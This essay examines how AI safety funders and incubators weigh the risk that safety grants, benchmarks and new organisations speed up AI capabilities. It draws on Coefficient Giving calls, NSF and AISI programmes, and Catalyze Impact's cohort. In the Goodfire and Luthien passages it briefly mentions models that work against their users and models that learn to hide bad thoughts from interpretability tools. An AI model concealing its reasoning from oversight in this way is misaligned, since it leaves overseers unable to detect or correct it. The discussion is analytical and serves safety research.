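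Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for capability evaluations covered abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, attacking computers and undermining human oversight. The funder wanted these evaluations partly because of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a step such as pausing training if its models reach a certain level of ability. Nobody can tell when the models have reached that level without a reliable test.

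Coefficient preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general abilities. It ranked a hacking test above a programming test, and a test of the hardest steps in a cyberattack above both. The aim was to make the results more meaningful, but this preference may also limit how much the tests speed up AI capabilities, because most customers have more use for an agent that programs well than for one that is good at the hardest steps of a cyberattack.

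AI research is an exception. Coefficient wanted to test how well AI systems can do it because systems that match top AI researchers could make capabilities grow faster than society can adapt. Coefficient also noted that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build such systems. The test that gives the clearest warning of rapid acceleration may therefore also be one of the best targets for companies trying to build the systems that could cause it.

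None of the call's requirements for new benchmarks dealt directly with acceleration. Coefficient required grantees to keep a representative set of tasks private, but this was to stop models from scoring well on questions they had already seen.

The call also came closer to work that the 2023 programme excluded. Coefficient offered to fund research on how much models gain from better prompts, extra training or the software around them, and said it would be excited to see work on optimising prompts. Evaluators need this research to estimate the most a model could do. One study that Coefficient cited found that extra training improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points. Developers can use the same finding to decide what to work on next. Under the 2023 rule, a reviewer would have struggled to decide whether such a study mainly measured agents or improved them.

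### Reasons to expect little harm from AI forecasters

Coefficient Giving discussed acceleration more fully in a call for proposals that closed in February 2026, on AI that can forecast events or support sound reasoning. It hoped to improve important decisions by governments and companies. It recognised that grantees might produce useful training data or encourage developers to chase higher scores, but thought the overall effect was more likely to be positive, citing the modest scale of the funding, the focus on downstream tasks, and a scope that avoided rewarding agentic or deceptive abilities.

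Coefficient planned to give $8 million to $10 million in total, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It later began winding down its forecasting fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. These sums are tiny compared with what AI companies spend, but a small grant can still have a large side effect if every company copies the result. If the grants are too small to affect AI progress, Coefficient has to explain why they are large enough to improve important decisions. The explanation may be that few others pay for such tools, but that argument is about counterfactual impact and would also apply to larger grants.

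Coefficient used "downstream tasks" to mean particular uses of AI, as opposed to fundamental improvements to models. A fact-checking tool fits this description better than forecasting does, because forecasting takes broad knowledge and careful reasoning. Forecasting questions are also attractive for training, since events eventually show which forecasts were right, and Coefficient offered to fund automatic generation of questions for this purpose. It also wanted projects whose results would apply to other kinds of decisions, and a method that helps with many decisions may help with many other tasks.

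Coefficient reported that AI models forecast more accurately when they are trained with more computing power. It thought the leading models might match the best human forecasters before 2030, even without special training. If so, general AI progress will bring much of the benefit, and grants to improve forecasting accuracy will mainly bring it sooner. Having it sooner could still be valuable if governments have to make their most important decisions about AI in the next few years.

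The case for funding work on sound reasoning is stronger. Coefficient expected AI companies to fix obvious errors, such as invented court cases, because these make products less useful. It wanted grantees to work on subtler faults that do not hurt sales. Mild flattery, for example, may please users, so companies have a reason to leave it alone. This follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to work on improvements that would not happen by default.

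The limits on scope are less convincing, because several of Coefficient's own examples come close to the abilities it wanted to avoid. One suggested tool would trace a claim through its sources to the original, which is a task for an agent. Others would break vague questions into measurable parts, which is part of planning, or tailor the explanation of a forecast to a particular decision-maker, which is part of persuasion. The tools may be harmless, but developers could reuse the abilities behind them.

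Coefficient also hoped that evaluations would create a "race to the top", with developers competing to make their models more truthful and consistent. It preferred projects that would publish results on an accessible website and keep adding new models. Developers are meant to train towards the benchmark, so the plan's value depends on what the benchmark rewards. A test for flattery is probably a good target, but a test of forecasting would also reward general reasoning.

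### Safety gains that come from better performance

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving standard performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. NSF planned to give $20 million over two years to universities and other nonprofits, and later announced awards worth $10.9 million. The agreement took a year to negotiate, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a forum post that quoted the exclusion rule.

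Suppose a team wants self-driving cars to hit fewer pedestrians. NSF would probably reject a proposal to train the cars' vision system on ten times as many street scenes, because the main result would be a more accurate system. A method that makes a car slow down when it detects something unfamiliar would be a better fit, even if it didn't improve accuracy.

This rule defends well against safetywashing, and reviewers can apply it with evidence such as the correlation test. It protects less well against acceleration. A proposal to develop RLHF, for example, might well have passed, because RLHF's main result was not better scores on standard tests. NSF also wanted methods that would work on state-of-the-art systems and be practical to deploy, which are the easiest methods for companies to adopt.

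NSF required each proposal to have four labelled sections, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and validation, and returned proposals without review if one was missing. A fifth section on side effects would have been easy to add, and the three to ten outside experts who usually read an NSF proposal could have challenged what applicants wrote in it. Open Philanthropy could only observe the reviews, so it could not apply its own judgement about acceleration to a particular proposal.

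### Calls with no rule on acceleration

The main page of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research does not mention that grants might speed up AI capabilities, although Coefficient planned to spend about $40 million in five months. The detailed criteria for each research area are in a separate guide. Some choices on the main page affect the risk indirectly. Researchers could propose more transparent designs for language models without having to make them competitive with mainstream models, and companies are less likely to copy an uncompetitive model. But Coefficient required every project to study language models or offer insights that might apply to them, and such insights can also help developers.

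Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with other governments, charities and companies. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Applications are closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

The five criteria in AISI's *How to apply* are relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and whether the team is likely to deliver. None concerns the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the first application form, which allows 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and 200 for the budget. The form has no question about side effects, so applicants would have to raise them unprompted.

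The criterion of practical use may favour projects that speed up AI. AISI asks applicants to consider the needs of industry or regulators, and the fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Private investors may also fund commercial alignment products. If Critch is right that more reliable products reach the market sooner, asking about acceleration matters more for such projects than for most. Each backer may score applications by its own criteria, so an AI company could openly favour research that helps its products, though this does not mean that any company has done so.

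AISI's process would suit a conversation about a project's side effects, such as speeding up AI capabilities. A research sponsor spends four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, and a panel independent of the sponsors then assesses it. Applicants may be more candid with a sponsor who does not score their proposal.

Reviewers may consider acceleration even if the funder's public documents never mention it. The Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictionalised grants based on real ones it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was $65,000 for a benchmark of goal-directed behaviour in language models, which agent developers also want to improve. None of the nine descriptions mentions acceleration, but the fund's managers had discussed it publicly at length in 2023.

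Even so, a published rule helps outsiders hold a funder to account. Open Philanthropy had stated its aims for the programme, so defun could ask whether two grants fitted them. Without a stated rule, critics can only say they would have decided differently.

### Restricting what the money pays for

A restricted grant pays only for an agreed project. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered such grants to projects inside for-profit companies. The restriction is weaker than it looks if, as Parikh feared with Conjecture, the grant frees money that the grantee would have spent on the project anyway:

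freed money = grant × (1 − counterfactual share)

Here, the counterfactual share is the part of the grant that pays for work the grantee would not otherwise have done. Suppose an agent company receives $500,000 for the office-work test but would have spent $200,000 of its own money on it. The counterfactual share is 60%, and the grant frees the other $200,000, which the company could spend on building better agents. Its accounts would still correctly show the whole $500,000 spent on the test. A funder can limit this problem by paying for things the company has little reason to fund itself, such as regulators' access to the test.

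The funder could also set terms for the agents that grantees use to try out a benchmark. Allowing only existing agents would keep grantees from improving them, but it might also make AI look less capable than it is. Letting grantees improve their agents if they keep the improvements private would give a more accurate warning. This condition would be hard to enforce on a company that sells agents.

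### Keeping tasks away from developers

Suppose the team behind the office-work test publishes 250 of its 300 tasks and keeps 50 private. A new agent completes 70% of the public tasks and 52% of the private ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the 18-point gap suggests that the agent had an unfair advantage on the public tasks, perhaps because its developer trained on them. But with so few private tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 33 points. A benchmark with only 10 or 20 tasks, which Open Philanthropy was willing to accept in 2023, is too small to split this way.

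Comparing the two scores can reveal memorised answers, but it is a poor way to detect acceleration. If training on the public tasks makes the agent better at office work in general, its score on the private tasks will rise too, and the gap will shrink. A large rise in both scores is good evidence that the test still works, but it would also worry a funder concerned about acceleration.

Private tasks can still reach developers. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants included money for running companies' models through their online services. Because these models run on the companies' own servers, the companies receive every task the agent attempts. A contract can forbid training on these tasks, but a grantee can't easily check that the company complies. Coefficient's 2025 call invited research on technical solutions, including secure hardware that could hide the test from the company and the model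 from the tester. Coefficient thought these methods would need significant breakthroughs.

A developer may have access to benchmark tasks that the public cannot see, as with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and extremely difficult mathematics problems. Leading models scored less than 2% when it came out, and OpenAI later reported 25% for its o3 model. Coefficient noted that OpenAI had run the test itself, had used much more computing power and had access to the benchmark. This makes the improvement harder for outsiders to interpret, though it does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Before paying for a benchmark, a funder should ask who else is supporting it and what they will receive in return.

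Chen and colleagues' agents raised their scores despite the secrecy, so a grant agreement should also cover how often the team will score a developer's models.

### Delaying or limiting publication

A funder can ask grantees to delay publication or leave out details that would mainly help developers. This is easier with a benchmark than with a discovery. For example, the team behind the office-work test could publish overall scores and a few sample tasks, and give the rest only to government testers. A finding about how all transformers learn is much harder to publish in part, because a short description may be all a developer needs. Participants in the 2023 debate about publishing interpretability research found no general rule, so a funder would probably have to decide case by case.

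If the team waits six months, safety researchers also go without the result. If developers discover the same thing during that time, the delay will have held back only the people the funder wanted to help.

Coefficient's 2025 call offered funding for guidance on how to disclose results responsibly and how to avoid making dangerous abilities into training targets, so funders may still be looking for good rules themselves. Applicants at a webinar for the Alignment Project asked whether publications would need the funders' approval, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Academic careers depend on publishing, so a funder that wants a say over publication should state this in the call.

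### Paying in stages

The Alignment Project pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. AISI's separate Challenge Fund normally pays at the end of a project, once AISI has approved a final report. A funder that still owes money has some power to insist on its conditions, since it could withhold a payment if, for example, a grantee published tasks it had agreed to keep private.

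Ordinary milestones show whether a grantee is delivering the work, so a project could meet all of them and still produce a benchmark that every AI company trains on. To address the risk of speeding up capabilities, one milestone should be a review of what the team plans to release, before it releases anything. Payment in arrears is also hard on independent researchers, who may not be able to work for months without income, so a funder that uses it may lose some good applicants.

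Many side effects appear only after the final payment. AISI recommends that Alignment Project grants last 6 to 24 months, while about five years passed between OpenAI's first work on RLHF and the release of ChatGPT. Funders can use staged payments to prevent a careless release, but not to stop a company from turning published research into a product years later.

### Questions for applicants

The criteria below restate these rules and conditions as questions for an application form. A short form could begin with the first three, and a reviewer could ask the remaining questions about projects that produce a benchmark, dataset or training method.

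| Criterion | Question to the applicant | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Is the main result a more capable model or agent? | Misses side effects and the applicant's other work |
| Source of the safety gain | Would safety improve if standard performance stayed the same? | Can pass methods such as RLHF that make models easier to sell |
| Largest plausible effect | What would happen if every AI company copied the result? | Depends on imagining uses that nobody has tried |
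| Progress by default | Would AI companies do this work anyway, and how soon? | Companies' plans are mostly secret |
| Narrowness of the task | Would training on this task improve other abilities? | Few applicants will have measured this |
| Agents used for testing | Will you improve any agents, and who will get the improvements? | Strict limits can make AI look less capable than it is |
| Access to tasks and scores | Who can see the tasks, and how often can a developer have a model scored? | Promises not to train on the tasks are hard to check |
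| Publication | What will you release, when, and who will see it first? | Delay can hold back safety researchers too |
| Use of the budget | Which parts would you pay for without this grant? | Applicants have a reason to answer "none" |
| Staged payment | What will you show the funder before each release? | Many effects appear after the last payment |

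## How incubators choose founders and shape new organisations

The questions in that table are meant for applicants who already have a project. An incubator often selects founders who have only a rough idea or are willing to work on someone else's. During the programme the founder may meet a partner who changes the plan, and an investor may change it again later. A grantmaker who dislikes how the office-work test has turned out can refuse to renew the grant. An incubator usually has nothing to renew, because its programme ends after a few months and the new organisation then depends on other people's money.

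An incubator's plans can change quickly. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit, set out in mid-2023 to help people become independent AI safety researchers. By the end of the year it wanted to start research organisations instead, partly because it thought independent research was a poor option for anyone with a mortgage and a family. The new plan may well have been better, but a donor who had approved the first one would have been funding something quite different six months later.

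### How Catalyze planned to select founders

In late 2023, Catalyze Impact asked donors on Manifund for $635,000 to run a three-month programme for up to 20 people, mostly in London. It wanted every participant to be "ambitiously altruistic, value-aligned, easy to work with". By value-aligned, it meant that they should care strongly about reducing the worst risks from AI. It had further criteria for two kinds of founder:

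- Researchers needed a good academic or engineering record, a strong understanding of AI safety, an aptitude for managing research and a promising proposal for an organisation.
- Entrepreneurs needed about two years of project management experience and strong problem-solving skills. Ideally, they had already started a successful company.

In its 2024 call for applicants, Catalyze Impact required only researchers to understand AI safety well. It asked entrepreneurs for roughly what an introductory course teaches. The entrepreneur in a founding pair will probably deal with customers and investors, so the founder who knows less about how safety work can speed up capabilities may make many of the decisions that affect that risk.

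Catalyze planned to show a shortlist of research proposals to a panel of experts with diverse opinions. It would judge the proposals on three dimensions: a clear path to impact, scalability, and how promising the panel thought they were. None of these explicitly covers the risk of speeding up capabilities, though a panel member who worried about it could call a proposal unpromising. Selecting for scalability can even increase the risk, because the side effects of an organisation's work spread faster when it grows quickly.

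Catalyze's pitch listed, among its low-likelihood risks, incubating organisations that "end up fast-tracking capabilities research over safety research". Its first remedy was to select value-aligned founders with a strong focus on impact. It would also help them write a charter that made the organisation's aims legally harder to change. For investors and board members, it would help founders vet candidates or suggest people known to care about AI safety.

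How low this risk is depends partly on how many organisations an incubator starts. If each of n organisations has an independent chance p of turning to capabilities research, then

chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Catalyze's first cohort produced 11 organisations. If each has a 5% chance of speeding up AI capabilities, the chance that at least one does is 43%, and with a 1% chance each it is about 10%. Catalyze later planned to run several programmes a year from 2026. Three cohorts of the same size would raise these figures to 82% and 28%. The 5% and 1% are only illustrations, and one bad case may be acceptable given the good that the other organisations do. But an incubator that plans to grow should expect to face the problem eventually.

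Catalyze's measures of success would not have shown whether an organisation had turned to capabilities research. In its pitch, Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of the organisations to raise more than $1 million within a year, and for the cohort to present about four papers at leading conferences within two years. Such an organisation could help meet both targets, and would probably find it easier to raise money.

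### Ryan Kidd's reservations

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS and one of Manifund's regrantors, gave Catalyze $15,000 to keep it going for three months. He thought the field needed more organisations to employ people coming out of training programmes like his, and he saw nobody else preparing to incubate such organisations. But he warned that Catalyze might help projects that contribute disproportionately to capabilities. He advised it to consider participants' value alignment and each project's capabilities-alignment trade-off when selecting projects and while incubating them. Ideally, he added, Catalyze would recruit an adviser with significant experience evaluating dual-use AI safety research.

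Kidd disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, that he expected many participants to be MATS alumni, and that he had co-founded the London office where Catalyze hoped to run the programme. These ties gave him reasons to play down the risk, so his warning deserves some extra weight.

Catalyze followed at least part of his advice. In its 2024 call, Catalyze asked for people who believed that preventing severely negative outcomes from AI was a priority. It also added a second round of selection after the first phase, which founders spent online working with possible partners. Catalyze then assessed each pair before admitting it to the London phase. By then a pair has a fairly definite project, so it is a good time to ask what would happen if an AI company copied it, though the call does not mention such a question.

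It does not mention a dual-use adviser either. In September 2025, Catalyze Impact advertised for a programme lead and a talent lead, who would both take part in final admission decisions. It counted experience founding an organisation or working at a start-up as a strong plus for both jobs, but did not ask for experience with dual-use research. Catalyze may get such advice privately, and Kidd could provide some of it himself. But a donor cannot tell from these documents whether anyone weighs the trade-off he described.

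### The eleven organisations of the first cohort

The first programme ran from November 2024 to February 2025 on a much smaller budget than Catalyze had wanted. It attracted over 200 applicants. Participants estimated that it had brought their founding plans forward by about 11 months on average, though this may be too high because they had just benefited from the programme. If the estimate is accurate, any side effects of the new organisations would also come sooner.

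The table sorts the eleven organisations' plans, as published by Catalyze Impact, by how they might speed up capabilities. Nothing in Catalyze's reports suggests that any of the organisations has done so.

| Organisation | Plan in early 2025 | Possible route to faster capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed start-up | Agents and tools that automate alignment research | The tools could automate capabilities research |
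| Lyra Research | Agents that do safety research with existing models | The agents could do capabilities research |
| Live Theory | AI-generated papers, tools and theories that adapt to their context | The methods could serve other research too |
| Anchor Research | Tests of how agents behave over days or weeks | Developers could train agents to stay on task for longer |
| Aintelope | Simulated agents with safety behaviours borrowed from nature | Brain-inspired mechanisms could improve agents generally |
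| Netholabs | Large-scale brain recordings from mice | Findings about brains could suggest new AI designs |
| Luthien | Ready-to-use software for controlling AI that may be untrustworthy | Companies could release agents sooner |
| Wiser Human | Threat models and stress tests of safeguards | Better safeguards could allow earlier release |
| TamperSec | A secure box that detects tampering with AI hardware | Little, and it could make models harder to steal |
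| More Light | Protection for insiders who speak up at AI companies | None apparent |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for safety-minded staff at AI companies | Little, since the fellows already work there |

Thibodeau's start-up and Lyra deserve the closest scrutiny because research agents can easily be redirected to a different goal. Unusually for the cohort, Thibodeau addressed dual-use risk directly. He planned to keep some of the infrastructure private and share it with vetted researchers and organisations, both because of that risk and "to preserve our moat" (an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy). However, if an AI company that did not compete with the start-up offered to pay for access, only the dual-use risk would be a reason to refuse, though a strong one.

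Ronak Mehta, Lyra's founder, argued that others were already using agents to automate capabilities research and that safety research would fall further behind unless someone automated it too. His first tasks were fairly specific to safety, such as fitting standard interpretability tools to newly released models. He wanted to have hundreds of agents working together within three months on harder problems, such as replicating a complex paper without its code, an ability that almost any AI researcher could use.

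Mehta also expected that within six months agents would be able to do most of the field's existing engineering and research. If he was right, AI companies would soon have had similar agents anyway, so Lyra would have sped them up very little. Lyra would also have had less to offer safety researchers, unless they were slower than the companies to build their own tools.

Both plans changed within months. Mehta and Thibodeau co-founded Coordinal Research, a nonprofit that automates technical safety research, and raised $110,000 from members of Catalyze's funding circle. Thibodeau had originally chosen a for-profit structure because he thought it would let him grow quickly. If Coordinal replaced his company, he moved to the structure most safety funders would prefer. Mehta said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. If he is right, the incubator bears much of the responsibility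 for Coordinal's benefits and side effects.

Netholabs raises a different difficulty, because both its possible harm and its possible benefit are remote. It works towards whole brain emulation, or reproducing a brain's workings in a computer. The company planned to record from tens to hundreds of brain regions in freely moving mice, test whether neural networks could imitate the recorded activity, and release datasets and scaling laws for its recordings. Some of this might one day inspire better AI, but mouse recordings are very different from the text and code that train language models. Many steps also lie between studying mice and making AI safer. A reviewer might learn more by asking how the work would reduce AI risk at all than by comparing the two possibilities.

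Luthien's benefit and side effect are both easier to imagine. Its software is based on AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is working against its users. Luthien raised almost $190,000 within two months. Its founder wants companies to have such controls in place before they deploy highly dangerous AI. By Critch's argument about reliability, some of the benefit disappears if companies without these controls would have waited to deploy it.

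### Customers and investors

Three of the eleven organisations were companies, and at least three others were considering a for-profit structure. Selling a product can sustain a safety organisation without grants. It also gives the organisation a reason to build what customers want, and AI developers are among the richest potential customers for research tools and tests.

Investors add to this pressure because they expect growth. Catalyze Impact runs a network for people and firms that care about AI safety and can invest at least $20,000 a year. To attract them, it cited a forecast that the market for technology that helps people use and govern AI safely would reach $276 billion by 2030. It also runs a circle for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year to nonprofit teams. These donors can leave the funding decisions to independent experts. A founder who takes their money has less reason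 to pursue a huge market.

Founders vetting an investor need to check more than whether it funds safety. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists a venture capital fund from Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the AI company xAI. The fund backs both safety research and start-ups that build agentic systems. It may still be a good investor, but a founder should ask how it would react if their company turned down a profitable contract for safety reasons.

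Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows how hard it is to tell whether commercial success has changed a company's mission. According to Contrary Research, co-founders Eric Ho and Dan Balsam left their previous employer in 2023 because they believed that reducing AI risk was the most important problem. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reported that by early 2026 Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Alongside the fundraising, the company started a new research programme that uses interpretability to shape what a model learns during training.

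Goodfire's *Intentional Design* presents its approach as a way to guide AI systems to share human values. It calls today's training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers can predict the result only in the broadest terms. More predictable training would probably help them align their models, but it would also save them money and failed attempts, so it could speed up capabilities.

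Critics were more worried about damage to interpretability itself. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the usual fear that if developers find and penalise bad thoughts inside a model, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form their tools cannot detect. The post also offers a partial defence, which is that Goodfire splits each training update into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply. This looks structurally different from penalising thoughts, but the writer did not know whether the difference was enough.

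Another defender thought the new programme was only one of Goodfire's research directions, since the customer projects they had seen did not involve training on interpretability. A critic replied that the company's marketing made the programme look central to its business. Neither showed that investors had caused the change. Goodfire had planned to apply interpretability from the start, so using it in training may be the next step in that plan.

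### Founders who change their minds

People can also take a project in a new direction by leaving. In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022 (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data so that agents could learn people's jobs through reinforcement learning. This is close to the office-work test, but intended for developers.

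Critics objected that money from AI safety donors had helped develop people who were now trying to speed up AI. Some also assumed that Mechanize would build on evaluations made at Epoch, but offered no evidence for this. Oliver Habryka wondered whether the new company would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

The defenders replied that Epoch had set out to understand where AI was heading and had never strictly been a safety organisation. The three founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time and believed that automation would bring enormous benefits, so they were acting on their beliefs. One investor in Mechanize feared AI that could match brilliant researchers more than AI that does ordinary jobs. A critic answered that better training environments would help developers build both.

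Jaime Sevilla, another of Epoch's founders, stayed. He wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, that Epoch's staff held a range of views, and that people who disagreed with him still relied heavily on Epoch's work. If he is right, value alignment would have been a poor test of whether Epoch's research was useful, although it might have predicted what some of its staff would do next.

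Catalyze's own criteria contain the same tension. In its 2024 call, Catalyze asked for a commitment to AI safety and a "scout mindset", which includes changing course when new information comes along. A founder who is willing to change course may eventually lose that commitment to safety. But selecting only people who would never change their minds would be worse, because they would be slow to notice that their safety project was not working.

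Long funding periods make such changes more likely to happen while an organisation is still spending a donor's money. In early 2023, Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025. One participant in the Mechanize debate asked whether an organisation should return or pass on unspent donations if its views have changed since it received them. Another asked where that duty would end, since 80,000 Hours had also changed focus, moving towards AI. An incubator or funder could settle the question in advance with a clause on what happens to unspent money if the organisation changes its purpose. Another commenter held Epoch's funders partly responsible because they could have asked more questions or demanded a guarantee.

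### What a charter can and cannot bind

When Catalyze Impact first announced its programme, someone asked how it would avoid repeating history, since all the leading AI companies seemed to have begun as attempts to found safety organisations. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had planned to build large models from the beginning and that DeepMind did not look like an attempt to found a safety organisation. In this commenter's view, safety motivated the founders of these companies, but they knew they would be building some of the most advanced models. If that is right, a charter to prevent this would have had to forbid the founders' own plan, and few founders would sign such a charter.

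Catalyze replied with the remedies from its Manifund pitch and added that it would help founders choose a legal structure. One option is the public benefit corporation, which Thibodeau had chosen. Under Delaware law, such a company must name a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects.

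This protects directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous contract, but it does not require them to turn it down. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. A donor or incubator without shares can neither sue nor vote. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also end the company's special status, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

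The wording of the charter matters more than the label. A promise to "make AI safe and beneficial" would allow almost anything described in this section, including, in its founders' view, Mechanize's plan. A ban on selling training environments to AI developers would be much stricter, and a court could tell whether the company had broken it, but it might rule out the customers the company needs to survive. To stop later investors from deleting such a ban, the founders could give someone who owns no shares a veto over changes to the charter.

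A nonprofit is held more firmly to its stated purpose, because it has no owners to receive its profits and must use its assets for that purpose. It can still set up a company, as OpenAI did. Neither structure binds people who leave. A charter at Epoch would not have stopped three employees from leaving to start Mechanize. California, where several of Catalyze's founders live, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining or starting a competitor.

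A commenter under Catalyze's announcement had another idea, which was to keep an option to buy each organisation later for a billion dollars. If the organisation became worth V, its owners could then expect to receive no more than

min(V, $1 billion)

Under the option, the owners of a company worth $2 billion would receive only $1 billion, so they would have no financial reason to grow it beyond $1 billion. But venture capitalists rely on a few huge successes and would probably refuse this limit. The option would also pass any further gains to the incubator, which would then profit from the growth it was trying to discourage. And a company that sells training data could speed up AI long before it was worth $1 billion.

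### Choosing the project before the founder

Because legal safeguards leave so much undecided, the initial choice of people and projects matters a great deal. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried choosing projects before founders. Its team listed about 300 ideas for reducing existential risk, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four. By December it was about to launch one of the four, a programme to prepare students for careers in US policy. It also ran its own project on AI advocacy.

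This order lets an incubator study a project's side effects before anyone's job depends on it. It also makes founders harder to find. Ben Snodin, who led the team, wrote that founders of AI projects needed to know the field, have contacts in it and be strongly motivated to reduce extreme risks, because these projects had an unusually high potential to do net harm. That made experienced entrepreneurs from outside the field less suitable, although the team had hoped to attract them.

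The work took about two and a half years of staff time, and Snodin estimated that five similar people could launch roughly two projects a year. The team stopped incubating mainly because funders were more sceptical than expected, AI projects were harder to incubate than others and the supply of founders was weaker. Some ideas also needed an existing team to take them up more than they needed a new organisation. Snodin had little confidence in his view of the founders because the team had run only one full search and could not offer candidates much financial security.

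Money is less of an obstacle in 2026, now that Project Tailwind pays founders to develop an idea, but Snodin's doubts about method still apply. His team had scored its ideas against a weighted list of factors, and he later thought it should have tried harder to understand the views of leading people in the field. An incubator that added "risk of speeding up capabilities" to such a list might learn less than from a long conversation with someone who had trained large models.

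Other programmes weigh people and projects differently. Talos Network, which is testing an incubator for AI policy organisations in Europe, selects mostly for character. It wants people with "the agency to build and the conviction to tackle hard problems". These criteria are probably enough for many policy projects, which produce little that a developer could train a model on. *Build the Future of AI Safety*, the website of a San Francisco accelerator, describes a review of each team's potential impact on safety and its commercial viability, but a company can do well on both and still speed up AI capabilities.

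Such criteria may also push incubators towards the wrong projects. One commenter on Catalyze's announcement argued that the most valuable new organisations are probably among the hardest to create. An incubator that makes every organisation a little easier to start will still mostly get the easy ones, whose founders have in-demand skills and ideas that are simple to explain. The commenter wanted Catalyze to spend much more effort on people whose ideas are hard to explain, but Catalyze's preference for a clear path to impact would tend to exclude them.

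The commenter was worried about neglected research, but the argument also applies to the risk of speeding up capabilities. Ideas that are easy to explain and draw on in-demand skills are often close to what AI companies already do, so those companies can use the results more easily. Few product teams want an unusual theory of how AI systems form goals, though work on such a theory may also produce nothing useful.

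The commenter suggested attracting people with less obvious ideas by guaranteeing them at least two years of financial support, because someone with six months of money has to choose a safe project. This conflicts with the lesson some drew from Epoch, that views can change before the money runs out. The commenter proposed funding the people for longer than the organisation. An incubator could promise founders two years' salary and release the rest of the budget in stages, reviewing the project's side effects before each payment. The founders would have time to explore, and could admit that a project had become dangerous without losing their income.

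## Expert advice and the decision to stop a project

A funder that pays in stages has several chances to stop a project that has become dangerous, but someone has to notice the danger and have the authority to act. If there are other funders, a refusal may not stop the project, because the applicant can apply to them.

### How one optimistic funder can decide for everyone

Suppose ten funders each consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is

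1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would do good. This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased and the estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic person acts. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

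In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single funder has a 16% chance of seeing the project as good. The chance that at least one funder makes this mistake rises to about 50% with four funders and 82% with ten. If the true value is −3, the chance is only about 1% even with ten funders, so the unilateralist's curse mostly affects projects whose harm is small compared with the errors in judging it. This is not very reassuring for AI safety, because estimates of acceleration can differ as widely as Christiano's and Habryka's did over RLHF.

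Giving every funder a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the ten wrongly rejects 10% of good projects, only 35% of good projects get past all of them. The table compares several rules, assuming each funder is wrong 10% of the time about both good and harmful projects.

| Rule for ten funders | Harmful projects that go ahead | Good projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 65% | almost 100% |
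| Two approvals are enough | 26% | almost 100% |
| Six approvals are needed | under 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Two objections stop it | almost 0% | 74% |
| One objection stops it | almost 0% | 35% |

Requiring a second approval stops more than half of the harmful projects and very few good ones. A majority vote does better, but by less than shown in the table, because real funders don't make independent mistakes. If all ten rely on the same adviser, they will all be wrong 10% of the time, and no voting rule will help. AI safety funders consult many of the same people and read the same forums, so their mistakes are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared.

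### Correcting for optimism

A funder can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a higher rating for projects that other funders could also pay for. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher for projects whose true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, when the errors in judging them are equally large. A lone funder should approve anything it rates above zero. With two funders, each should require a rating of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. A funder that requires a rating of 1 turns down about half of the projects it rates above zero.

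*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum reply, argues against seeing the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects any group of agents. Funders who account for the curse by setting higher thresholds suffer much less from it, which supports this argument. But each funder has to guess how many others might fund the project and trust them to be equally strict.

Funders could also share what they know before deciding. If nine funders have turned a project down because they think it is dangerous, the tenth should become less confident about funding it. Their rejections should matter much less if they had run out of money, so funders need to share their reasons as well as their decisions. Sharing a reason can be risky if it explains in detail how to misuse the work.

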